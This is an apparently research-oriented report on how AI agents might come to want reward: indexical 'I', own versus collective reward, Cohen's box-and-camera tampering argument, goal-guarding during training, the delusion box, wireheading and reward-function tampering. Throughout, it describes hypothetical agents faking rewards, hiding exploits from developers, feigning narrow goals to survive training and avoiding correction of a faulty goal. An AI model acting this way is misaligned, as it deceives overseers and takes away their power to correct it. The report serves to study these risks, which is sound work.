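The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency* gives the main objection, which is that Anais, standing near François, may have the same beliefs and desire as he does, yet she runs for help while he ducks. Cappelen and Dever answer that "François ducks" is an action available to François and not to her. Ofra Magidor likewise says that Jack runs by lifting Jack's legs and Jill by lifting Jill's. Stephan Torre objects that availability isn't enough, because if Anais had a magical power to make François duck but didn't know it, she wouldn't use it.

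Cappelen and Dever also describe a robot, Robbie, that has a map of the world on which Robbie is one object among others, labeled "R". Robbie compares the map with a set of target maps and acts to bring the world closer to them. To make Robbie want reward, engineers could add a target map with a high number beside R. Robbie would then work for its own reward but, in Cappelen and Dever's view, would have no first-person thoughts.

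Whether this counts as Robbie wanting its own reward depends on how R gets its position. If Robbie's own GPS receiver supplies the position, the same software in a second robot will place R wherever that robot is. Each robot will then work for its own reward number, so the label behaves like "I". If engineers instead tie R to Robbie's serial number, the second robot will work for Robbie's reward number.

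Ruth Millikan had proposed something like the label in her essay on the myth of the essential indexical. She suggested that each of us has an inner proper name for ourselves, wired directly to our own muscles, which we express with the word "I". Morgan thinks this may be right about "I" but can't be right about "now". A single mental word for "now" that refers to 3pm when thought at 3pm and to 8pm when thought at 8pm is an indexical, because its reference depends on when someone thinks it. And a separate word for each moment couldn't be wired to anything, because nobody would ever use it twice.

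Morgan's argument also applies to "I" when many agents run the same weights. Any inner self-name in the weights is present in every instance. If it refers to A when A uses it and to B when B uses it, it is an indexical for the same reason that "now" is. Millikan's proposal works for people because each person's self-name is in only one head.

The sceptics are right that an agent can act without a desire about itself. In Cappelen and Dever's other example, Herman closes a door because he wants Nora to be safe, and Morgan agrees that such "worldly desires" may lead straight to action. Any-reward and register agents would be like Herman, so they could act on their wants without a first-person desire.

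An agent's desire for its own reward is harder to rewrite this way. In *Selfless Desires*, Nolan (2005) imagines two amnesiacs in hospital, D and E, who know that D faces hours of painful surgery but not which of them is D. Each wants not to be D. If we replace the first person with names, D's desire becomes the desire that D not be D, which is impossible to satisfy, and E's becomes the desire that E not be D, which is satisfied no matter what happens. Neither seems to be what a frightened patient wants.

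The sceptics can reply that the two patients hold those odd desires in an unusual way, which would make this another case of Frege's puzzle. Morgan (2023) finds this kind of suggestion in Magidor and in Cappelen and Dever. Magidor also denies that first-person attitudes require replacing possible worlds with centred worlds.

This reply makes it harder to explain why different agents behave alike, a problem that García-Carpintero's *The philosophical significance of the De Se* helps to bring out. Philosophers have wanted different people to be able to share a belief or desire partly because this allows general explanations, on which people who want the same thing tend to act alike. If A wants A to be rewarded and B wants B to be rewarded, they want different things, and their similar behaviour needs some further explanation. Someone studying a thousand instances that all fake their own scores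 would want to say that they share one motive. The sceptics can say that too, but only by appealing to the way each instance holds its desire, which reintroduces the first person.

### Is every desire about oneself?

Lewis went to the opposite extreme and held that all desire is de se, even desire that seems impersonal. On his account, to want there to be no avoidable misery is to want to be someone who lives in a world without it. He compared the crusader who wants this with a snob who wants to live in a better part of town, since both want to live in a certain kind of place.

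Nolan objects that we also have preferences about worlds that don't contain us. For example, he would much rather his parents had lived happily without children than been tortured to death by kidnappers six months before his conception. Lewis's account leaves out that preference because Nolan exists in neither world. On that account, wanting terrible things not to happen becomes wanting not to be around when they do.

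The any-reward reading runs into the same problem. U_any can score a world in which developers never trained the agent. If three instances of a rival model get 0.9 each there, the score is 2.7. A utility function that needs a marked individual has nothing to mark in that world, at least if the mark has to fall on the agent, and so gives it no score. The omission of i and t from U_any is therefore a substantive claim about what the agent wants. (Shutdown is a different matter. A world in which developers delete the agent at noon still contains the agent that morning, so Lewis's account can represent an agent that wants others to get reward after it has gone.)

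A defender of Lewis could say that this hardly matters in practice, because an agent exists in every option open to it. Nolan replies that such preferences still affect regret, and that they can affect choices when people hold odd beliefs. For example, someone who wished never to have been born might pay a charlatan who claims to have a time machine. In a language model, a difference would most likely show up in its answers to hypothetical questions, such as whether its developers should have trained the rival model instead. Nolan counts what people say as evidence of what they want, though not proof.

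### Agents that predict themselves

The programs AIXI uses as hypotheses predict percepts but take actions as given. None of them describes the process that chooses AIXI's actions, and none could do so exactly, because AIXI is uncomputable and its hypotheses are all computable. AIXI can learn that its actions move an arm at terminal 1, but not that a machine there is computing its decisions.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds the theory without this gap. Its agent considers whole "universes" that include both itself and its surroundings, and it predicts its own next action as well as its next percept. It therefore has to be uncertain about itself, and it can learn about the world by observing its own actions.

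For example, suppose that an agent and another player are either both cautious or both bold. A cautious player takes the safe option 90% of the time, and a bold one takes it 10% of the time. The agent thinks the two cases are equally likely, so it expects the other player to choose the safe option with 50% probability. If the agent then finds itself choosing the safe option, it raises its probability that both are cautious to 90%, and its probability that the other player will choose the safe option to 82%. AIXI would treat its own choice as an input and not as evidence, so its estimate would stay at 50%.

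Meulemans and colleagues show that this kind of resemblance doesn't have to be built in. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, and the theory gives more weight to shorter descriptions. The agent's predictions become accurate over time if the true universe is among its hypotheses. This condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains the agent and may contain others that are modelling it. Meulemans and colleagues meet it with reflective oracles, a mathematical device that can answer questions about programs even when those programs use the device.

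The new agent follows evidential decision theory, choosing whichever action would be the best news about what happens. It therefore cooperates with an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma, where the standard analysis recommends defection, because mutual cooperation gives it more reward than mutual defection. Self-prediction changes the agent's beliefs and therefore its choices, but the agent still seeks reward that arrives in its own percepts, as AIXI did. Self-prediction also doesn't determine which copy's reward the agent should count after noon, because the agent, like AIXI, expects one continuing sequence of actions and percepts.

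Meulemans and colleagues point out that the foundation models behind current AI systems also predict actions and percepts together. A language model learns in pretraining to predict every speaker in a conversation, and later one of those speakers is the model itself. Language models therefore start with much of what a self-model requires, which AIXI lacks, and they also have the word "I". This means they could explicitly want their own reward, but it doesn't make them more likely to want that than reward in general, which they could represent just as easily.

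## Can training settle which meaning the agent learns?

Ordinary training can't favour one reading of "wanting reward" over the others. It changes an agent according to the reward it earns, and the own-reward, any-reward and register readings all lead to the same actions, and so to the same reward.

### Why the readings agree

Suppose instance A is solving a coding problem on its own, its score will go into register 7, and each action a earns reward r(a). Other instances are working on other problems, and A can't affect their scores, which add up to some total C. If A is an own-reward agent, or if it wants a high number in register 7, it values action a at r(a). If it is an any-reward agent, it values the action at r(a) + C. Adding the same C to every option doesn't change which option is best, so all three agents write the same code and get the same score, and training on those scores can't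 favour one motive over another.

Changing where the score is stored wouldn't help much. Suppose A cares only about register 7, but the training program picks one of a hundred registers at random and A doesn't know which. A's score has a 1% chance of ending up in register 7, and otherwise A can't affect the number there. So A still does best by choosing the action with the highest r(a). It would lose interest in the task only if it knew that its score was going somewhere else.

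Training can separate an own-reward agent from an any-reward agent only if some actions affect someone else's reward. Suppose A can earn 0.7 by sticking to its own problem, or earn 0.6 and raise B's score by 0.3. An own-reward agent sticks to its problem, while an any-reward agent helps B because that adds 0.9 to the total instead of 0.7. If the update to A's behaviour uses only A's score, training favours the first choice, but only weakly. Suppose the two levers of the one-weight agent from the start of this report give rewards of 0.7 and 0.6. If the agent is equally likely to pull either lever and the step size is 1, its weight moves by 0.025 per attempt on average. If only one episode in a thousand offers such a choice, the average falls to 0.000025 per episode, and an any-reward agent could keep its motive through a long training run.

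### The box and the camera

Reward data can also leave open which event counts as the reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) examined this ambiguity with a thought experiment in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. This removes the usual worry that developers have picked the wrong goal. Developers point a camera at the box, software reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Nobody can give the agent a program that simulates the real world, so it has to learn how its actions affect its reward.

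Two hypotheses explain the rewards the agent has seen. The distal hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis is that reward equals the number the camera records. ("Distal" means far from the agent's own computation, and "proximal" means close to it.) As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, both hypotheses fit every past reward perfectly, so an agent that started out 99% confident in the distal hypothesis would still be 99% confident after a million rewards.

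The agent can tell the two meanings apart by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Suppose the box normally shows 0.6, but drops to 0.5 for one step if the agent spends that step holding up the paper instead of working.

| | Box shows | Camera sees | Reward if distal is right | Reward if proximal is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary step | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
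| Paper with a 1 on it | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

When the agent gets a reward of 1, its confidence in the proximal hypothesis rises from 1% to 100%. The test could not have come out the other way, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera. Cohen and colleagues therefore write that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". When developers send a high reward to indicate that something in the world is good, no observation can rule out that the good thing was the sending of the reward.

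The argument doesn't depend on the box. In an example from the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the agent may suspect that it gets reward when its camera detects a smiling person, and test this by gluing a photograph of a smile to the camera.

Whether the test is worth running depends on how long the agent expects to go on collecting reward. If the proximal hypothesis is right, the agent gains 0.4 on every remaining step, including the one it spends on the test. If the distal hypothesis is right, it loses 0.1 once. With 1% on the proximal hypothesis and H steps left, the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.4H − 0.99 × 0.1, which is positive once H is at least 25. (This ignores the chance that someone notices the paper and switches the agent off.)

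Cohen's *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (2022) lists the assumptions behind the argument. Four of them imply that the agent would run the test. The agent must form hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. It must plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes knowing when information is worth what it gives up to get it. It must not start with an overwhelming bias towards the distal hypothesis. Finally, there must be a test that requires the agent to give up little. Two more assumptions, about how much power such an agent could gain, imply that it would compete with people for energy. Cohen and Hutter explain this conclusion for general readers in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*.

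### Would the agent run the test?

In his case against the reward-seeker, Turner objects to the first assumption, since an agent that doesn't care about reward has no reason to wonder where it comes from. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to spend the first few rounds working out what produces reward and the remaining rounds doing it. Cohen thinks an agent that has learned this habit will try it in other settings and find that it works there too.

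A commenter on the essay answered that forming a hypothesis is different from acting on it. A monk, for example, may believe that a drug would feel better than any meditation and still refuse to take it. Cohen replied that an agent that learns from reward what counts as success, and then pursues success, is optimising reward whatever its deeper motive.

This is convincing about what happens inside the game but less so about the scoreboard, because a player who studies the score in order to win may have no interest in a display that shows a false one. The video-game agent also has to see its reward while it acts. A language model typically doesn't, but it does see other evidence of success, such as test results. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes an assistant that treats its user's praise as information about its goal.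 That assistant might come to want the words of praise themselves and look for ways to produce them without pleasing anyone.

The interviewers also raised the comparison with evolution, which selected people for having descendants without making them care much about it. Cohen thinks evolution is a poor guide because it selects only on lives that people have led. It could not prepare anyone for sperm banks before they existed, whereas a training program with a learned model of the world could try out a policy in situations that never came up, including one in which the box and the camera disagree. But the learned model would have to supply the reward for that imagined case, and the two hypotheses differ on which reward to supply.

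Cohen accepts that some agents have a strong bias towards the distal hypothesis. To a chess program that has only ever encountered chess, "the world is a chessboard and winning brings reward" is a far simpler theory than one involving a planet, a computer and a memory cell that records who won. If simpler hypotheses get more weight, as they do in AIXI, then 20 extra bits of description would make the proximal hypothesis about a million times less likely than the distal one. In the example above, the test would then be worth running only if the agent had about 260,000 steps left. But an agent that does useful work in the real world has to understand cameras and computers anyway, so it can describe the proximal hypothesis in few extra bits.

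Developers might try to create the bias on purpose. One of Cohen's interviewers suggested putting paper in front of the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count, perhaps by pressing a button. Cohen answered that the proximal hypothesis can change to "reward is what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which is slightly longer but still fits everything the agent has observed. Enough corrections of this kind might make the proximal hypothesis too complicated to take seriously, and he would like people to investigate that.

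The easiest assumption to break is that the agent loses little reward by running the test. An agent that cares only about its next five rewards would leave the camera alone in the example above, since it needs at least 25 steps to come out ahead. An agent that no longer sees its rewards can't run the test at all. Cohen concludes that it should instead maximise the average of the reward under the two hypotheses, weighted by its confidence in each. It would put some resources into making the box show a high number and some into protecting a paper with a 1 on it. If keeping the paper in place lowers the box's number by 0.02, the paper is worth having once the agent gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of more than about 5%. A language model that never sees its reward is in much the same position, so if it starts out unsure which event counts as reward, acting in the world won't necessarily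 make it more certain.

Cohen has also designed an agent that breaks the assumption of rational planning. It judges each plan by the worst outcome that any of its plausible models predicts, so it avoids doing anything very new, such as holding paper up to a camera. He doubts that developers would build such an agent by accident. Even using estimates he deliberately biased towards optimism, he gave only a 10% chance that, if developers ignored the problem, every dangerously advanced agent they ran would happen to break at least one assumption.

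None of this helps determine whose reward the agent wants. The agent in the thought experiment, like AIXI, maximises the reward it receives by definition, and it uses the sheet of paper to learn what controls that reward. An any-reward agent could run the same test and conclude that there should be a sheet of paper in front of every agent's camera.

### A narrow or a wide recipient

For trained agents, then, any claim about the size of the recipient needs its own argument. Anders Cairns Woodruff and Alex Mallen offer one in their 2026 post about on-episode and beyond-episode reward.

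They expect a model may start with a wide idea of itself. Pretraining text tends to refer to an AI system in the singular and by name, as though all its running copies were one thing. Developers then often train the model to have a consistent character. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, for instance, aims to provide "a stable foundation of identity" and applies the same constraints to every instance. If most of the reinforcement learning comes after this, a model that begins to think about "my reward" may mean the reward of every instance with its weights, or even of every model called Claude. They count the model that tried to sabotage research on cheating as only weak evidence for this, because researchers had built that model to cheat.

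Whether the wide want lasts depends on whether training episodes affect one another. Their main example is the model that trainers reward, in a separate episode, for honestly reporting how it did a task. A model that wants reward for all its instances may worry that if it reports a trick, the developers will fix the loophole. Suppose the fix would cost each of 1,000 later episodes 0.01 of reward. Hiding the trick then saves later instances 10 units in total, at a price of perhaps 0.3 in the current episode. The wide model hides the trick and scores badly, and training weakens whatever led it to do so. An on-episode reward-seeker reports the trick and takes the full reward. (Developers might never use the reports to fix anything, but it could be hard to convince a model of that.)

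Collaborative coding could have a similar effect. If several instances work on the same code and each gets reward for its own part, an instance that stops to help another lowers its own score. A wide model might also try to alter the grader for later episodes or leave hints for them, but this takes effort and a monitor may penalise it. Contests between copies punish a wide want even more. If two copies debate and the winner gets 1 and the loser 0, the total is 1 whoever wins, so a model that cares equally about both copies has no reason to argue well.

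Woodruff and Mallen think current training mostly lacks these interactions, so a wide want could survive simply because nothing opposes it. They expect the interactions to become more common as developers train models to work together and keep training them while they are in use.

Under this pressure, training might narrow a wide model's want to the current episode. Or the model might learn to act during training as if its want were narrow, so that training leaves the want unchanged. Woodruff and Mallen call this goal-guarding. In the honest report example, a goal-guarding model would admit the trick and accept losing the loophole, because it expects to do more for its other instances later.

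Goal-guarding is hard because the model has to understand how training would change it and plan around that. Woodruff and Mallen also give reasons why reward-seekers in particular might fail at it. Some may want reward for all instances but only in the near future, so they would have no reason to care how later training changes them. Narrowing a reward-seeker's goal may also take only a small change, since the model would still want reward and only its idea of "me" would have to shrink. Reward-seekers are also constantly tempted to act on their goal. A model that secretly wanted to make paperclips would have no chance to make any during training, so it would lose nothing by playing along. A model that wants reward for its copies gets a chance to help them every time a report could protect a loophole, and each time it gives in, training has another opportunity to change it.

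Other considerations favour the goal-guarding model. It has a reason to behave well when developers inspect it, whereas an on-episode reward-seeker doesn't care whether developers deploy it. An on-episode reward-seeker already thinks about its graders, so it has much of the knowledge that goal-guarding requires. It may also start to care about other episodes after training ends. A slight shift in that direction would hardly change what it does in the current episode, so it has little reason to resist the shift, and notes passed between instances could spread the change. More speculatively, a model that reflected on its situation might find the boundary between episodes arbitrary.

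For reward-seeking models in the near future, Woodruff and Mallen tentatively give these credences:

- 55% to on-episode reward-seekers
- 25% to beyond-episode reward-seekers that guard their goal during training
- 20% to beyond-episode reward-seekers that don't

So the narrow want is the most likely single outcome, but the two kinds of wide want total 45%. The estimate rests mainly on their doubts that near-future models will be good at goal-guarding, and on their expectations that some episodes will interact and that a model's sense of self is easy to change. They also mention that Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally expresses concern about a conversation ending, which suggests that it partly identifies with the single instance. That seems like weak evidence, since a model could learn to talk this way from human writing about endings without having any view about whose reward counts.

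An experiment they propose could settle much of the disagreement. When a goal and a strategy together lead to low reward, training could change either one. If it usually changes the goal, training on interacting episodes will produce on-episode reward-seekers, but if it usually changes the strategy, the models will keep their wide want and learn to hide it.

### Smaller than an episode

Training might also favour an agent that seeks reward for only part of the episode. Reward changes the weights only through the return on each action, so when reward and return differ, training follows the return. Redwood Research concludes that training would then favour an agent that cares only about its current action, which it calls a return-on-the-action seeker.

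Discounting alone doesn't create a meaningful difference between the two meanings. The return at step t equals rₜ + γGₜ₊₁, so once the current reward has arrived, the agent at step t has the same interest in the future as the agent at step t+1 and would be content to leave the next decision to it. Their interests diverge when the return at one step includes something that the returns at other steps don't.

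One training method does this deliberately. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, adds a separate approval score to the return on each action. Redwood Research thinks the resulting agent could be safer than an on-episode reward-seeker and just as useful. After training, developers could set the approval scores to zero and tell the agent so. Every action would then have the same stake in the final result and would work towards it, but each would still care only about itself, and it is very hard to seize control of anything in one action. (MONA doesn't guarantee such an agent, since a patchwork of narrower wants could do equally well.)

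The same thing can happen by accident. Many training programs limit how far a single result can move the weights, for example by clipping the advantage, which is the amount by which an action's return beats the average. Suppose a program clips advantages to between −0.2 and 0.2. A safe action always has an advantage of 0.2. A risky action has an advantage of 1 in half of cases and −0.2 in the rest, so it averages 0.4 and brings in more reward. After clipping, the safe action still averages 0.2 but the risky one averages 0. Training therefore strengthens the safe action, even though an agent that cared about reward or even about return would choose the risky one. Redwood Research notes that clipping might even favour agents that care about their own future influence, rather than agents that care about return.

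How plausible these agents are depends partly on what counts as an action. If each action is a single word fragment, a model can hardly work out the return on every one. It could rely on habits that have the same effect, but Redwood Research considers this kind of agent somewhat less likely when actions are that small.

### Sub-agents and fresh starts

Meinke has raised two objections to the expectation that models will want reward indexically, meaning for this instance or this episode. The first is about pretraining. Human writing is full of goals about the world, such as curing a disease, and few people want a disease cured only within the current conversation. So if pretraining shapes what a model wants, the model may be more likely to want reward as something out in the world than to want it here and now. This goes further than the wide self that Woodruff and Mallen describe, because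 a model that wants reward for all its own instances still wants it for itself.

His second objection is that common kinds of training encourage instances to identify with one another. A model with a large task may send out copies of itself, called sub-agents, to do parts of it. On a long task, it may also run out of room for text, write a summary of its progress and continue from that summary alone. In both cases, the work goes better if each instance treats the others' success as its own. Meinke expects current training to include a lot more of this cooperation than contests between copies.

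The pressure he describes does push the agent to seek reward for more than a single context, but perhaps not for anything beyond the episode. If a grader scores only the finished project, all the sub-agents belong to one episode, and an on-episode reward-seeker would cooperate with them fully. Woodruff and Mallen, however, expect trainers of collaborative coding to score each part separately, because separate scores identify more precisely which actions helped. Under that scheme, an instance loses reward by helping another. Much therefore depends on which scheme developers use, and they could easily use both.

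When all the sub-agents share one score, training can't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own project from one that wants reward for every copy of itself, because both will help any copy they meet during training. They would behave differently only if they met a copy working on a different project.

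## Will the agent fake its reward?

The agent in Cohen and colleagues' thought experiment held a sheet of paper in front of its camera to find out which event counted as its reward. An agent that already knows this could leave the paper there and collect a reward of 1 at every step. Theorists first worked out whether a rational agent would do so by analysing idealised planners like AIXI, which receive their reward as part of their input.

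### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) introduces the delusion box, an imaginary device that can change an agent's inputs before the agent receives them. At each step the agent sends out an ordinary action and a short program, and the box runs the program on the next input. The initial program leaves inputs unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that sets every reward to 1, the highest possible. The box stands for any practical way to do the same thing, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers the reward.

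Suppose the agent gives a probability of P to the box being real. If it uses the box and the box is real, it gets 1 at every step. If the box isn't real, it might get nothing, so using the box is worth at least P. If the agent ignores a real box, it gets its usual reward, which averages r̄. Ring and Orseau then make the comparison as unfavourable to the box as they can, by assuming that an agent that ignores the box gets a perfect 1 whenever there is no box. Ignoring the box is therefore worth at most

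P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1 = 1 − P(1 − r̄)

The agent will use the box once P is larger than this, which rearranges to

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that would otherwise get no reward uses the box by the time it is 50% sure that the box exists. An agent that would otherwise average 0.5 uses it by the time it is 67% sure, and one that would average 0.9 by the time it is 91% sure. These are upper limits. If the agents expected the same average reward whether or not the box existed, they would use it as soon as their probability that it exists passed that average, which is 0%, 50% and 90% respectively.

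However well the agent does honestly, the threshold stays below 100% unless its reward is already perfect. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, notes that an agent can push P as close to 1 as it likes by exploring, if the box is there to find. He also points out that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs, although they look formal. (Ring and Orseau call them "statements" and "arguments" themselves.)

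*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* gives a short proof that faking earns the most reward when there is no uncertainty. Suppose faking always brings a reward of 1, doing the task brings at most 0.9, and the agent can fake in every situation. An honest step then loses at least 0.1. The agent can't make up the loss later, because it could have had the maximum at every later step anyway. The proof's weak point is the assumption that the agent can always fake. It wouldn't apply if the agent could fake only after reaching some part of its environment, or if someone might catch it.

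Once every reward is 1, the agent gains nothing from doing its task well, but it still has a reason to keep running. Ring and Orseau argue that it may come to behave like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

### Goals that an agent checks against its own inputs

Ring and Orseau asked what three other agents would do with the box, and only one of them mostly left it alone.

A goal-seeking agent has a goal it can reach once instead of a reward, and each extra step halves the value of reaching it. The agent judges whether it has reached the goal from its observations alone. Suppose the goal is to boil a kettle, which takes 10 steps, and a string of 3 observations would look exactly like a boiling kettle. Using the box is worth at least P × 2⁻³ and boiling the kettle is worth at most 2⁻¹⁰, so the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%. This agent uses the box at a much lower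 P than the reward-maximising agent does, because faking the goal takes far fewer steps than reaching it.

A prediction-seeking agent tries to predict its next input. It programs the box to show something monotonous, such as an endless row of zeros, so that its predictions are always correct.

A knowledge-seeking agent wants to rule out as many theories of the world as it can. Inputs it writes itself rule out almost nothing, so Ring and Orseau argue that an ideal version of this agent won't use the box consistently. They conclude that knowledge-seeking may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. Hibbard replies that this agent has a very specialised goal, and that people will want to build agents for many other purposes.

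The fault therefore affects any agent that values some pattern in its own inputs, because the agent can produce the pattern without producing what the pattern normally indicates. Faking is less damaging to the reward-maximising agent in one respect, because it has to overwrite only the reward and so continues to see the world accurately. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite their observations, which blinds them. Ring and Orseau think this makes those two agents the better comparison with human drug users.

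### What faking looks like under each reading

Ring and Orseau's reward-maximising agent is an own-reward agent, since it values the reward in its own input. The other readings predict different behaviour.

Suppose instance A's score used to go into register 7, but engineers now send it to register 8 and have left register 7 running with a 0 in it. A can do its task, overwrite its reward on the way in so that it receives a 1, write a 1 into register 7, or start 1,000 tiny learning programs and give each of them a reward of 1. The last two options distract A from its task, so its own reward falls to 0.2.

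| | A receives | Total over all recipients | Number in register 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do the task | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Overwrite its own reward | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Write to register 7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Start 1,000 tiny learners | 0.2 | 1,000.2 | 0 |

An own-reward agent overwrites its own reward. It lost interest in register 7 when the engineers moved its score, and it would do the same with the new location if they moved the score again. A language model that never sees its reward has no input to overwrite, so the closest it can come is to change the score before the training program reads it. An on-episode reward-seeker gains only if the change takes effect before its own episode's reward is final, so it has no reason to break next week's grader.

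A register agent attached to register 7 writes the 1 there, even though the number no longer trains anything. The agent is also easy to satisfy, because an ordinary 8-bit register can't hold a number above 255. Once the register holds 255, the agent only has to keep it there.

The delusion box wouldn't help the register agent, because showing A a 1 in register 7 wouldn't change the 0 the register held. If the agent understood the box, it would know this. The same is true of an any-reward agent whose screen shows everyone's rewards, since changing the screen wouldn't create any reward.

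The any-reward agent starts the tiny learners. The lever-pulling agent with a single weight needs about as little compute as a recipient could, since it only picks a lever, gets a reward and adjusts one number. Millions of these updates would take no more arithmetic than a large language model uses to write one word fragment. In each case a training process assigns a number and uses it to change an agent, so these rewards aren't forged in the usual sense. The any-reward agent might still refuse to count recipients this simple. Ordinary training wouldn't have settled whether it counts them, because the agent's own episodes never involved them.

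In *Defining AI wireheading*, Stuart Armstrong says that an agent wireheads if it manipulates a narrow channel that is supposed to measure its goal, so that the channel stops measuring it. For example, an AI tasked with raising air pressure wireheads if it builds small pressurised domes around the barometers, but probably not if it fills the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide, which is a bad outcome of another kind. Starting a million tiny learners is closer to the carbon dioxide case, because the agent leaves every existing reward channel intact but the developers get no useful work.

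### Adding up rewards or averaging them

Starting the tiny learners is attractive because U_any adds up reward over all recipients. If the agent cared about average reward instead, and A were the only recipient besides the learners, starting them would give an average of 0.999 and overwriting its own reward would give 1. It would therefore overwrite its reward, as an own-reward agent would.

Now suppose there are 999 other instances, each receiving 0.5. If A overwrites its own reward, the average rises only from 0.5001 to 0.5005. If it starts the learners, the average rises to about 0.75. But A could raise the average to 1 by shutting down the other 999 and overwriting its own reward. A summing agent would never do that, because it would lose the others' 499.5 units of reward.

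A reader of Armstrong's essay noticed the same problem with barometers. An AI that wanted high pressure around all barometers might destroy all but one and drop that one into the core of Jupiter.

The averaging agent has nothing left to do once every recipient gets the maximum, but the summing agent can always use more computers to reward one more recipient. If an any-reward agent ever became powerful, this difference would matter more than anything else about what it wants, and ordinary training gives no reason to expect one version over the other.

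### Judging the future by today's goal or tomorrow's

An agent could also make itself easier to satisfy by changing its own goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess agent that sends its moves through a text interface and gets back the position and a reward. Because of a bug in the interface, the agent can send a certain command to replace its own utility function, the rule by which it scores what happens, with one that always returns 1.

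Whether the agent sends the command depends on how it values the future. Let hₖ be everything that has happened up to step k, and let uₖ be the utility function that the agent has at step k. A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have by then:

V = E[u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …]

A realistic agent scores every future moment by the utility function it has now:

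V = E[u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …]

An ignorant agent uses the same formula as a realistic agent, but it predicts the future as if it would keep choosing actions the way it does now, no matter how it modified itself.

For example, suppose that γ is 0.9, so a steady reward of 1 is worth 10, and that honest chess brings the agent 0.6 per step. If it changed its utility function, it would stop caring about chess, play badly and earn only 0.1 per step. The agent might also be able to hack the chess program so that it always sends a reward of 1. (The figures assume that each change takes effect at once.)

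| | Play chess | Change its utility function | Hack the chess program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic agent | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Ignorant agent | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Realistic agent | 6 | 1 | 10 |

The hedonistic agent changes its utility function, because its future self will rate every outcome highly. The ignorant agent sees no difference between playing chess and changing its utility function, so it might make the change by accident. The realistic agent refuses, because by its present standards a future of bad chess is worth very little. Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove a general version of each result. They show that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, any change it makes to itself will leave it pursuing its original goal just as well.

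But every agent in the table hacks the chess program. The agent's original utility function is "the last reward I received", so a stream of forged rewards scores perfectly under both its current and future utility functions. Everitt and colleagues note in a footnote that their theorem concerns changes to the utility function and doesn't stop an agent from changing the inputs to it. Everitt and Hutter (2016) address that case in a companion paper, with an agent that treats reward as evidence about what is valuable, not as the thing to maximise. They also use the agent's own beliefs to restrict its actions, so developers don't have to list everything that would count as wireheading.

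### Tampering with the function and tampering with its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways an agent can tamper with its reward. A reward function is code that takes in information about the world and returns a number. An agent can change the code, or it can leave the code alone and feed it false information. Both differ from exploiting a badly designed reward function. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* also distinguishes input tampering, in which the agent gives the reward function the inputs it would receive in a good outcome, from specification gaming, in which the agent really does bring about what the function rewards, but the designers never wanted it.

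Their example of tampering with the code is a small grid containing one diamond and two rocks. The developers want diamonds in a goal area and no rocks there. Each diamond in the area earns the agent either +1 or −1, as does each rock, and the agent can flip these values by stepping on certain tiles. The values start out reversed, with rocks earning +1 and diamonds −1. A user stands nearby and will correct the values if the agent walks past.

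An agent that maximises the reward it will receive flips the diamond number to +1 and collects everything, for a reward of 3. If it let the user correct the numbers, it could get at most 1.

The remedy is to make the agent evaluate possible futures with its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-rewriting programs. Let Sₜ be the state of the world at time t and Θₜ the settings of the reward function at that time. An ordinary agent at time k maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over later times, while the redesigned agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ). Flipping the diamond number no longer helps the agent, because the sum doesn't depend on future settings.

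The agent's next move depends on whether it considers how its goal could change. The realistic agent foresees that it would stop collecting rocks if corrected, so it avoids the user and keeps its faulty goal. An agent that plans as though its present goal would stay in charge has no reason to avoid the user, so it passes by, gets corrected and collects the diamond. The 2016 paper treated this second kind of planning as a hazard, since an agent that ignores the effects of changing itself might damage itself. In the 2021 paper, it makes the agent easier to correct. Which kind of planning is better depends on whether developers worry more about accidents or about losing the ability to change the agent's goal.

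The remedy also depends on some assumptions about the world. For example, the reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the reward function, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that the agent would cooperate.

An agent that judges outcomes by its current reward function can still tamper with that function's inputs. In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only a few squares and can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. The current reward function counts the pictures as diamonds. A self-driving car could similarly exploit a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived without going anywhere.

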